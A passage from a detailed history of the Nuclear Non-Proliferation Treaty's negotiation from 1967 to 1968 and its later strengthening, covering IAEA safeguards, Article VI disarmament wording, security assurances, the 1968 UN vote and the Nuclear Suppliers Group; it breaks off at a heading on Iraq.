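In the summer of 1967, two members of each delegation in Geneva began informal technical talks. Bunn, who led the American side, had got to know his Soviet counterparts on walks in the mountains. His instructions did not allow him to go beyond the existing American position, so he wrote a new draft without consulting Washington first. It combined Fisher's idea with language from the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, the IAEA's own standards and earlier American texts. Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation suggested that states could accept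 IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states", and Bunn used this in the draft. It meant that Euratom's members could negotiate one agreement with the IAEA as a group, and the treaty would not have to name Euratom.

The four diplomats revised the text until they thought both capitals might accept it. Neither pair had authority to offer it, so they agreed that the Americans would report it to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets would report it to Moscow as an American one. The American cables went to many officials, including opponents of any change. Foster privately told Rusk what had happened.

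The cable that followed is consistent with Bunn's account. Foster (1967), in *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, reported on 1 September that the Soviets had "presented" him with a draft, which Roshchin had not yet discussed with Moscow. Foster named Antyasov and Shustov as the Soviet participants and did not mention Timerbaev. A cable written partly to hide the draft's origin is poor evidence of who thought of what. Bunn was writing almost forty years later, though he had access to declassified records. The second part of the official history, released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), relies on these cables and calls the text a "Soviet compromise".

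### From the September text to January 1968

The September draft required each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards" on all its peaceful nuclear material. Negotiations with the agency had to start within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the resulting agreement had to take effect within another eighteen months. The Euratom Commission told its member governments on 13 September that the American and Soviet positions were gradually converging, according to a summary of the European Commission (1967) memorandum.

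West Germany still objected that the text covered buildings as well as material, and that Euratom, as a supranational body, might not count as states acting "together". It also feared what diplomats called a guillotine, in which IAEA inspection would start automatically if Euratom had no agreement by the deadline. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, wrote to Rusk in October that his government would not accept "double controls". Even so, he was the moderate in the cabinet, and two officials had reportedly urged the chancellor to block the treaty.

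On 27 October, experts from the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons completed a list of five demands:

- Safeguards should apply to material and not to facilities.
- Inspection in their countries should rest on an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.
- Under that agreement, the IAEA should verify Euratom's safeguards.
- Nuclear fuel supplies should continue while the two organisations negotiated.
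- No deadline should weaken Euratom's position in the talks.

The Americans answered with a new draft on 2 November. Under it, each state would negotiate an agreement with the IAEA and accept the safeguards which that agreement laid down. The draft dropped the phrase "IAEA safeguards", although Fisher told Roshchin that the result could not conceivably be anything else. Roshchin wanted the phrase restored, because Moscow had persuaded its own allies to accept a single system. A week later he suggested nearly the same words in a different order, which tied the safeguards more closely to the agency's existing system. Foster advised Rusk to accept, but Rusk refused because he feared losing the Euratom countries, and the Soviets withdrew the suggestion. The British thought the two sides had almost agreed on the wording.

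Gromyko complained that the Euratom countries wanted verification "en famille" and that the IAEA would only check papers. The Americans replied that the agency would do more than read Euratom's records, though it would not repeat all of Euratom's work. They said it would use Euratom's findings as long as it could satisfy itself that no material had gone into weapons. On 2 December Johnson tried to soften the charge of discrimination by offering to put American nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, but the Soviet Union did not.

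In January 1968 Roshchin said the Soviets would accept the November text if the Americans formally repeated Fisher's remark that the result could only be IAEA safeguards. The Americans instead offered to state that the safeguards must enable the agency to provide assurance that no diversion was taking place, and the Soviets settled for that. Roshchin gave his government's approval on the morning of 18 January, and that afternoon both delegations submitted identical drafts that now included an Article III. American officials guessed that the Soviets feared further delay because states without nuclear weapons were due to hold their own conference in August. They also thought that China's weapons programme and the Middle East war of 1967 had given the Soviets reasons besides West Germany to want the treaty.

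The article covers all nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state's peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere. It also bars all parties from supplying such a state with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce fissile material, unless the material will be under safeguards.

### Delayed ratification and INFCIRC/153

Article III left most of the practical questions to later agreements with the IAEA, including how often inspectors could come, which rooms they could enter, and whose measurements they would use. Foster had pointed out in September 1967 that Euratom's members could protect themselves by withholding ratification "if negotiations became sticky".

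They did so, and delaying ratification also postponed the eighteen-month guillotine. For a state that joined late, the period would begin no later than the day it ratified, so a government that had signed but not ratified faced no deadline. West Germany signed on 28 November 1969, after Brandt had become chancellor, and ratified only in 1975, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. Bunn mistakenly includes it among the Euratom members that signed on 1 July 1968, which he lists as all but France. The superpowers badly wanted West Germany in the treaty, so its absence gave its negotiators considerable influence over the rules.

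A Safeguards Committee open to all IAEA members worked on those rules in Vienna from June 1970 to March 1971. The agency had designed its existing system for particular reactors or shipments, whereas the NPT covered a country's whole civilian programme. Ungerer (1971) describes the divisions from West Germany's side in *Safeguards*, a collection of articles by five of the negotiators. Countries with little nuclear industry wanted a quick result, and some states would have kept the old system. Industrial countries that had not ratified wanted lighter methods. Those outside Euratom, such as Japan, insisted on the same treatment as Euratom members.

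After 82 sessions the committee had a model agreement, which the IAEA published as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153). National authorities in each state would keep accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA would verify them. This extended Fisher's arrangement for Euratom to every state.

Inspectors would normally go only to "strategic points", agreed in advance, where they could best measure or watch the material. A state could refuse a particular inspector. The agency had to protect commercial secrets, and the agreement capped the time it could spend on routine inspections. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote in the same collection that the limits ranged from one visit a year at a small research reactor to several person-years of inspection at a large reprocessing plant, enough for inspectors to be there continuously. Some visits could be unannounced. The agency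 could also ask for a special inspection if the routine ones did not give it enough information.

Ungerer saw these limits as guarantees against undue interference. Kratzer thought the system effective but not foolproof, and stressed that the IAEA had to base its judgement on objective evidence rather than a government's word. Ryukichi Imai, of the Japan Atomic Power Company, was less comfortable with the drafting. He recalled that delegates had not always understood the agreed wording in the same way, and that much depended on how the IAEA and each state filled in the details.

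### How material accounting works

Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, and to deter it by the risk of discovery. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which needs further enrichment before it is practical for a bomb, it uses 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These are planning figures, and a skilled designer can manage with less, as the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

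The basic calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking. The operator measures the stock at the start of a period, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves and compares the result with a new measurement at the end. The gap is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The table shows an illustrative balance for an invented plant that makes plutonium fuel.

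| Item | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, measured | 120.0 |
| Receipts | + 300.0 |
| Shipments | − 310.0 |
| Stock that should remain | 110.0 |
| Closing stock, measured | 109.2 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.8 |

A gap of 0.8 kilograms can arise without theft, because scales and chemical tests are never exact and some material sticks to pipes and filters. If the plant's combined measurement error is about 1 kilogram, this gap is ordinary, but a gap of 8 kilograms would need explaining. The method works less well at larger plants. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

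A dishonest operator could also falsify the books so that they balanced. Inspectors therefore compare the plant's records with the state's reports and measure randomly chosen items themselves. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and someone has emptied four of them to obtain 8 kilograms. An inspector who tests 25 cans has a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can, and one who tests 50 has a 94 per cent chance. Seals and tamper-proof instruments reduce the work because inspectors need not remeasure material that nobody could have touched since it was last measured.

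### Undeclared sites

All these checks start from what a state has declared. If the owner of the invented fuel plant had a second, secret plant supplied with unreported uranium, the balance in the table would be the same. Article III covers all material in peaceful use, declared or not, but routine inspectors went to declared places and had few ways to find others. Mines were exempt from safeguards, so uranium could disappear before it entered the accounts.

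American officials knew before the treaty was finished that Article III's safeguards would cover only declared facilities and would not stop a deliberate secret programme. In December 1967 Philip Farley, a senior State Department official, argued that the article therefore added only "marginal additional assurance" and proposed replacing it with a general statement in favour of safeguards. He did not think the treaty should fail over Article III.

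The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency disagreed, arguing that suspicion between neighbours was one of the main reasons countries might seek the bomb. Egypt, for example, would go on suspecting Israel unless someone inspected Israeli plants. Farley was right about secret programmes, but he underestimated how useful the accounts could be. As the CIA had warned in 1963, civilian industry was bringing more countries within reach of a bomb. With safeguards in place, a government could no longer count on quietly taking plutonium from its power reactors, and might have to build separate plants in secret, at much greater cost. The IAEA did not get better tools for finding such plants until later, mainly through the Additional Protocol of 1997.

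## What states without the bomb asked for and received, 1967 to 1968

States without nuclear weapons set out their terms before the superpowers had a joint draft. On 19 November 1965, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028 (*Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, 1966). It called for a treaty without loopholes, an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and a step towards disarmament.

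The draft of August 1967 offered little in return to states that agreed to forgo the bomb. It mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as an intention. It recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, provided for one review conference after five years and set no end date for the treaty.

American officials knew that this would lose them support. In April 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote to Rusk about other countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" (declassified memorandum in Burr, 2018, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*). A month later the Japanese foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told Foster that other countries would be hard to persuade unless the nuclear states committed themselves to scaling down and eventually disarming. Foster said that disarmament had to come one step at a time, and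 offered a statement of intentions, with a review conference that could examine progress toward them. On 16 September Miki raised the matter with Rusk, who did not want a legal requirement and pointed out that China and France were taking no part in the negotiations.

### The Mexican amendments

Three days later, Jorge Castañeda, who led Mexico's delegation in Geneva, proposed writing such a requirement into the treaty. His government had played a leading part in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Its final aim was general and complete disarmament, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

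Castañeda's speech is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967). He called the draft "on the whole clearly satisfactory" and left Articles I and II alone. He objected that the nuclear powers had put most of their own promises in the preamble, where they bound nobody, and he wanted to turn them into legal obligations. He made four main proposals:

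- Advanced countries would have a duty to help others develop peaceful nuclear energy.
- Nuclear-weapon states would provide nuclear explosions for civil engineering to states that had given up making them.
- The treaty itself would protect the right of states to form regional nuclear-weapon-free zones.
- Nuclear-weapon states would have to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

He also suggested that the treaty take effect after about sixty ratifications, and that two of its depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies, be non-nuclear. The final text requires ratification by the three depositaries, all nuclear-weapon states, and forty other states.

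Castañeda asked the nuclear powers only to promise to try to reach disarmament agreements with each other, since he thought they could not promise to succeed. Demanding specific measures in the near future, he said, "would be tantamount to opposing the very existence" of the treaty. He admitted that a promise to try would be an "imperfect obligation", since no sanctions would back it.

Fisher then discussed the American decision to build a limited missile defence, which McNamara had announced the day before. He said it was aimed mainly at China and did not accelerate the arms race with the Soviet Union. The non-aligned delegations were not reassured. One of Castañeda's colleagues told the Americans that these delegations now expected the nuclear powers to keep arming while the treaty restricted everyone else. She added that most of the delegations liked the Mexican proposals, although India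 and Brazil wanted them to go further.

The American delegation advised Washington that non-aligned governments would treat the response as a test of whether they could still change the treaty. Canada's delegate was more protective of the existing draft, and told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament on 5 October that members should not disturb the agreed articles without very good reasons.

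Fisher and Roshchin went through the amendments on 2 October. They readily accepted the one on nuclear-weapon-free zones, which became Article VII, and rewrote the other three. Castañeda had no major objection when Fisher showed him the results on 24 October. The Soviets would not submit the new articles until the dispute over inspection was settled, so the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament did not receive them until 18 January 1968. One delegate told the committee that the draft now had eleven articles instead of eight.

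### A duty to negotiate

The Americans would have preferred to strengthen the preamble rather than add an article on disarmament. In September 1967 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had warned Rusk that such an article would raise the problem of verification and be impossible to negotiate. But Roshchin told Fisher, "We will be negotiating here for many years," and saw no harm in acknowledging this in the treaty.

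The Americans and Soviets then removed the parts of Mexico's article that might cause trouble later. The American delegation objected to the words "with all speed" because other countries could use them at a review conference to accuse the nuclear powers of failing in their obligations. The two sides also cut the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". Washington would not endorse nuclear disarmament separately from general disarmament, since NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces. The Americans wanted to mention verification, but the Soviets thought this would make the non-nuclear countries suspicious and was unnecessary, because everybody knew that the United States would reject any measure it could not verify. The two sides settled on the phrase "effective measures".

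On 8 February 1968 Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal told the committee that the obligations in the new draft were "considerably weaker" than those in Mexico's. She proposed restoring the word "nuclear", adding "at an early date" and mentioning a complete ban on nuclear tests somewhere in the treaty. The State Department welcomed her moderation and hoped that accepting the changes would win non-aligned votes. The Soviet Union agreed on 10 March, and the next day it and the United States submitted a joint draft. The final wording is in the International Peace Institute's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

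| | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | Final Article VI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | each nuclear-weapon state | every party |
| How quickly | "with all speed and perseverance" | "at an early date", for ending the arms race |
| Purpose | "to arrive at further agreements" | "effective measures" |
| Measures named | a test ban, an end to weapons manufacture, destruction of stockpiles and delivery systems | none, apart from a treaty on general and complete disarmament |

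Article VI of the NPT commits governments to "pursue negotiations in good faith", which binds them less tightly than a timetable would. In 1966 Sweden suggested 1 July 1967 as a target date for an agreement to stop producing fissile material for weapons. The United States welcomed the idea, but the Soviet Union opposed such a ban, and the date passed without an agreement. If the NPT had contained a deadline of this kind, missing it would have been a clear breach. Under Article VI, two governments can negotiate for years, fail to agree and each blame the other's terms. To show a violation, a critic has to prove that one of them was not seriously trying. The phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, but the article sets no date of any kind for nuclear disarmament.

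India wanted the treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and Spain wanted it to include an obligation to destroy weapons. Brazil wanted the money saved by disarmament to go to developing countries through a UN fund. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official history, the superpowers refused to list any specific measure in the treaty. In April 1968, participants at a symposium organised by Pugwash, a movement of scientists opposed to nuclear weapons, generally agreed that Article VI was too vague to work. One Indian participant wanted members to be free to leave after seven years if they saw too little progress.

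### Nuclear energy and peaceful explosions

Industrial countries feared that the treaty would hold back their nuclear industries. West Germany worried about losing the civilian by-products of military research, and Italy wanted to be sure that Europeans could still build a uranium enrichment plant. The Americans reassured both. In August 1967 the Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissile material below the market price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN development fund. The Americans were less receptive to this proposal because they thought it was too much to offer in return for signatures.

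The August draft already had an Article IV, based on a Soviet text. It protected the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop peaceful nuclear energy and their right to take part in exchanges of information. Castañeda argued that states which permanently gave up certain experiments should receive the scientific benefits as a right. His proposed version, which American diplomats cabled to the Department of State, gave countries able to help "the duty to contribute, according to their ability".

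Fisher and Roshchin refused to accept a "duty" to help. At the October lunch Castañeda suggested that countries able to help "shall contribute", but Fisher wanted "cooperate". In the final text they "shall also co-operate in contributing". Nigeria and other developing countries improved the article in 1968. All parties now undertake to "facilitate" exchanges of equipment and materials as well as information, and countries giving help must consider the needs of developing areas.

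Article IV does not specify which technologies the right includes, only that their use must conform with Articles I and II. The United States said publicly that even separating plutonium was compatible with peaceful use if it was done under safeguards. In April 1968, American officials told Australia that it could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material under safeguards, but could not build a prototype explosive. Meanwhile, as Burr notes, Washington was working with European allies to keep secret the technology of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A member could develop the technology itself, but had no guarantee that anyone would sell it the machines.

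Peaceful nuclear explosions mattered more to many delegates then than a few years later. Castañeda thought no other question worried the non-nuclear countries as much. He said that if they gave up the right to carry out such explosions, somebody had to guarantee them the benefits. Article V lets these countries obtain the benefits through an international body or by direct agreement with a nuclear-weapon state. The price must be as low as possible and exclude research costs. When the Ethiopian delegate worried about monopoly pricing, the American Samuel De Palma promised that foreign and domestic customers would pay the same.

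Brazil insisted on the right to make its own nuclear explosives for peaceful use. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said that either all nations should have that right or none should. His objection had some force, because the United States said these explosives were indistinguishable from bombs but was still considering them for its own construction projects. The United States later dropped the idea, and Burr calls Article V, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions, virtually a dead letter.

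### Reviews, duration and withdrawal

Japan wanted regular review conferences so that non-nuclear countries could check whether the nuclear states were keeping their promises. West Germany, Romania and Spain wanted them to happen automatically every five years. The superpowers accepted a Swedish compromise in Article VIII, under which a majority of the parties can call further conferences at five-year intervals after the first. Britain added that the conferences should consider the aims of the preamble, where the test ban and the destruction of stockpiles had ended up. A conference can criticise a nuclear-weapon state but cannot compel it to act.

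Changing the treaty is much harder. Non-nuclear states disliked the nuclear powers' veto over amendments and the risk of being bound by changes they had not approved. In the final version, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, but it still needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, every member of the IAEA's governing board and a majority of all parties. Any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can therefore block an amendment adding a timetable to Article VI.

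The treaty's duration caused a longer argument. Both superpowers had proposed a permanent treaty in 1965. Italy and Japan suggested letting members leave if disarmament made no progress within five years, but Rusk told the Italian ambassador in February 1967 that Moscow would never agree. Italy then asked for a limit of 15 or 20 years. The Americans proposed a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty, with an explicit right for each party to leave afterwards. In January 1968 the Soviets accepted the conference but deleted that right to leave.

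Article X requires a conference 25 years after the treaty's entry into force, at which a majority of the parties must decide whether the treaty will continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". It sets no expiry date and does not let the conference choose to end the treaty. Many accounts nevertheless say that the treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and the National Security Archive writes that Washington "acceded to 25 years". The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, as the U.S. Department of State records.

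A member can leave sooner if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk, and gives three months' notice with an explanation to the other parties and the Security Council. The country itself judges what those interests are and whether they are at risk. Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could combine this right with its freedom to develop civilian technology. It could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", meaning that it had everything it needed to make weapons material, then withdraw and build a bomb. The analyst thought the United States would have to keep a presence around the world so that vulnerable countries did not feel pressed to do this.

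### Why security assurances stayed outside the treaty

Countries giving up the bomb wanted security promises from those that kept it. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, distinguishes positive assurances, which are promises to help a country under nuclear attack, from negative assurances, which are promises not to launch such an attack.

In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed adding a negative assurance to the treaty, a promise by nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members that had none on their territory. This would have covered India and Sweden but not West Germany, where American weapons were stationed, so the United States opposed it. Most non-aligned countries liked it. The United States later offered a promise that would exclude only states taking part in an attack with a nuclear power's help. In February 1968 a Soviet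 diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, told Bunn that this was unacceptable because it would forbid a nuclear strike on West Germany, and neither promise went into the treaty.

Positive assurances, or promises to help a victim of nuclear attack, met resistance within the US government. In 1966 Fisher drafted an article requiring treaty members to provide such help, but the State and Defense Departments opposed any new commitment, and Rusk warned of trouble in the Senate. A year later the Soviets showed India a draft declaration stating that a nuclear attack would create a "qualitatively new situation" in which the Security Council, particularly its nuclear-armed permanent members, had to act. Rusk told Gromyko in June 1967 that he preferred a Council resolution. He feared a commitment that might draw the United States into war with the Soviet Union, for example if Moscow supported China against India.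 Gromyko answered that the Soviet text did not go beyond what the UN Charter already required.

A resolution suited the Americans because they could state an intention without asking the Senate to approve a new obligation. It also kept assurances out of the treaty, and they feared that any treaty article on the subject would reopen Kosygin's proposal. For the same reason, they opposed a clause against nuclear blackmail that West Germany proposed, though they did not reject it outright.

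The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain read out their declarations on 17 June 1968, and the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 255 two days later (Burns 1969, *The Nonproliferation Treaty*). The official American history acknowledges that the resolution and declarations "added nothing to existing obligations" under the UN Charter.

India mainly feared China, which had promised nothing. Any permanent member could veto action by the Security Council, so the Soviet Union could have blocked help if it sided with China. Rusk worried about this possibility. In December 1967 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, told Canada's high commissioner that with China and Pakistan so close, she had to keep open the option of making nuclear weapons. He had warned her that India might lose Canadian aid and nuclear cooperation if it refused to sign, and she replied that she had already considered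 this.

Stronger assurances might not have changed Gandhi's mind. American officials had heard in 1967 that India was beginning to treat the assurances and the treaty as separate questions. Gandhi also objected to the treaty's basic division of states, and in April 1968 she called the treaty "merely a consolidation of the status quo between the nuclear haves and have nots". Sarabhai, who opposed an Indian explosive programme, asked for both better guarantees and a freeze on the superpowers' arsenals.

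### The vote of June 1968

When the General Assembly took up the treaty in the spring of 1968, the United States planned to keep countries close to a bomb, such as India, from influencing the many that had no prospect of one. Brazil was campaigning against the draft. Its foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, had accused the superpowers of trying to deny developing countries a technology of their own.

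Mexico again looked for changes that would win support. Its representative, Alfonso García Robles, told the Americans and Soviets at the outset that his country would vote for the treaty even if they changed nothing. *Report of the Representative of Mexico* (García Robles, 1968) describes how the Latin American delegations agreed on six suggestions and delivered them on 16 May. Fifteen days later the superpowers returned a revised treaty that contained two of the suggestions almost word for word and parts of three others. García Robles thought the improvements brought in at least twenty more votes than the superpowers had expected, though he was reporting on his own work and the figure may be too high. He considered the guarantee of an international body for peaceful nuclear explosions perhaps the most important gain.

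On 12 June the Assembly approved a resolution on the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, while India, Brazil, Argentina and France were among the abstainers. The sponsors chose to "commend" the treaty rather than endorse it, which made it easier for undecided governments to vote yes. The draft resolution circulated by the United Nations also stated that effective steps to end the arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament had to follow.

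Some states in the majority might not join the treaty. Sweden, Libya, Thailand, Pakistan, Indonesia and Chile voted yes but said that this did not commit them to join. Israel also voted yes and never joined. Japanese diplomats had told the Americans that Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and Argentina and Chile were watching what Brazil would do.

France objected that the treaty would neither stop proliferation nor produce disarmament. Its defence minister, Pierre Messmer, also argued that the treaty would make countries without the bomb more dependent on those that had it. French officials privately told the Soviets that France would not interfere and would encourage West Germany to sign. China, still outside the United Nations, denounced the treaty as collusion against China.

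Some American allies also had doubts. Australia voted for the resolution, but its prime minister, John Gorton, had told Rusk that he did not want to give up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years when nobody could know how the region would develop. Rusk thought Gorton sounded almost like de Gaulle. American intelligence reported strong unhappiness in Italy over the "second-class status" of non-nuclear countries.

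### One bargain or several

Later writers often describe the treaty as one exchange, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. Graham and Tomero (2000), in *Obligations For Us All*, call it a "fundamental bargain". But when Walker read the British records, he was struck by how little attention or concern the negotiators had for Articles IV and VI, which cover peaceful technology and disarmament.

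The British files are incomplete on this question because Fisher and Roshchin did most of the work on those articles between themselves. American cables from the autumn of 1967 show weeks of bargaining over the articles, but they also show that both men mainly wanted wording that would win votes while conceding little. When the Soviets argued against mentioning verification, they said an important purpose of Article VI was "to make points" with the non-nuclear countries.

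The order of events also counts against the idea of a single bargain. The superpowers had agreed on Articles I and II nine months before Castañeda spoke, and neither had made disarmament a condition. West Germany and its neighbours then won concessions on NATO's nuclear arrangements and on inspection, because the superpowers badly wanted West Germany's signature. The non-aligned countries had less leverage and obtained less specific promises.

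Those promises still became part of the signed treaty. Castañeda had told the committee that the treaty's parts "must be indissolubly linked". Matthew Harries, a historian whom Burr quotes, argues that Article VI made clear that the inequality "was intended to be temporary". In March 1968 Foster briefed Johnson and the National Security Council on what might follow the treaty. He mentioned a full test ban and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, although neither was making progress. He also raised a new proposal to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, which he said could "take some pressure off of us" over the test ban.

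## How a weak treaty gained members and stronger rules, 1968 to 1997

The NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970 with 46 members, by Asterisk's count. Most of them, such as Botswana, Jordan and Nepal, had little or no nuclear industry. France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out, so the treaty did not bind two of the five recognised nuclear powers or several of the countries most interested in a bomb. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a "white picket fence" because it served more as a signal than a barrier.

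Many industrial countries took years to ratify the treaty after signing it. The dates below come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work for diplomats.

| Country | Signed | Ratified | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | July 1968 | January 1969 | under 6 months |
| Sweden | August 1968 | January 1970 | over 1 year |
| Australia | February 1970 | January 1973 | nearly 3 years |
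| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 | over 5 years |
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 | over 6 years |
| South Korea | July 1968 | April 1975 | nearly 7 years |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | over 6 years |
| Switzerland | November 1969 | March 1977 | over 7 years |

West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had held out for inspection rules they could accept, and Japan wanted terms as good as theirs. The five European countries ratified together on 2 May 1975, three days before the first review conference opened in Geneva.

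By then the treaty had 91 members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Review Process*, but the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (1975) lists only 58 that came to the conference. Seven countries that had signed but not ratified, including Japan, Egypt and Switzerland, could take part but had no say in the decisions. Argentina, Brazil, Israel and South Africa attended as observers. Iraq, a full member since 1969, also asked to be an observer.

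Membership then grew steadily, mostly as non-aligned countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America joined. It reached 114 by the end of 1980 and 141 by the end of 1990. The rules changed less steadily, usually after someone had evaded them.

### The trigger list and India's test

Article III forbade members to sell non-nuclear-weapon states any equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material unless safeguards applied, but it did not specify which equipment. In 1971 the main exporters began meeting under Claude Zangger, a Swiss academic, to agree on a list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published it in September 1974. It is called a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country.

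The list covered material and equipment but not technical knowledge. France did not take part and could win orders by setting looser conditions. Suppliers also disagreed about buyers outside the treaty. Canada and the United States came to argue that such a buyer had to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, while others thought it enough to safeguard the exported item and what it produced. On the looser reading, a country outside the NPT could buy a reactor and open only that reactor and its products to inspection, while a country that joined had to open its whole civilian programme to buy the same one.

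In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from the Canadian-built reactor that had worried the CIA in 1963, and the reactor used American heavy water. Canada and the United States had supplied them under agreements for peaceful use. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). When the minister asked how anyone could stop the technology from spreading further, Kissinger evidently had no answer.

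At about the same time, a scientist working for Pakistan stole uranium enrichment know-how from a civilian project in the Netherlands, as Mark Hibbs recounts in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, a collection edited by Squassoni (2021). The oil crisis of 1973 had increased demand for reactors, and France and West Germany were competing with the United States to sell them. American officials feared that sellers would offer enrichment or reprocessing plants to make their bids more attractive. A year after India's test, the CIA listed ten countries that might follow.

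### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Kissinger and President Richard Nixon had been dismissive of the NPT, but after India's test Kissinger approved talks among exporters. He did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote", and thought other countries should share the work. He chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference.

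France's participation was then crucial, because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without it. French officials feared that poorer countries would accuse them of joining a "cartel". In April 1975 Kissinger promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in London that month, and later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

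The promise of consensus soon allowed France to block a stricter rule. Canada wanted suppliers to demand full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. France refused because this would be "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", which it had rejected for itself. The United States had favoured the idea in its first proposals, but Kissinger would not risk losing French participation, and Canada gave way.

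In November 1975 the seven agreed on guidelines. A buyer would have to accept safeguards on whatever it bought from the group's trigger list, protect its plants and materials against theft, and promise not to make any nuclear explosive. The list went further than the Zangger Committee's because it included technology, such as the know-how for running a centrifuge plant. Suppliers would also use "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. George Vest, a senior State Department official, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

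The guidelines have never been binding under international law. Each government applies them through its own export licences, and the group makes no collective decisions on sales. According to the group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Many non-aligned countries were still suspicious, because they had accepted the NPT partly for the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV, and now the exporters were deciding in secret what to withhold. The suppliers had the IAEA publish the guidelines in 1978, partly to answer that complaint.

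By then the group had grown to fifteen members and had stopped meeting. President Jimmy Carter's administration had revived the demand for full-scope safeguards, which France and West Germany still opposed. The guidelines remained in use but did not cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that Pakistan's buyers were trying to use this gap to obtain inverters, electrical devices that centrifuges need.

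### Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan

The United States could demand much more of its allies than the guidelines required of any country. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when American troops were leaving the country, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and American help with South Korea's power reactors. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant early the following year.

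The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the suppliers' guidelines with ending French reprocessing aid to South Korea and Pakistan. The guidelines may have helped, but France had insisted that they not affect contracts it had already signed, and such cases were still left to talks between governments. In South Korea's case, American pressure looks like the stronger cause.

Taiwan had ratified the treaty in January 1970, but it had a research reactor of the same Canadian type as India's and was working on ways to extract plutonium. In 1976, under American pressure, it promised to stop all reprocessing work. A senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States in 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Both governments relied on the United States for their defence and much of their nuclear supply, which gave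 American officials leverage that inspectors lacked. Pakistan was less dependent on the United States and continued its nuclear programme.

### What Iraq had hidden

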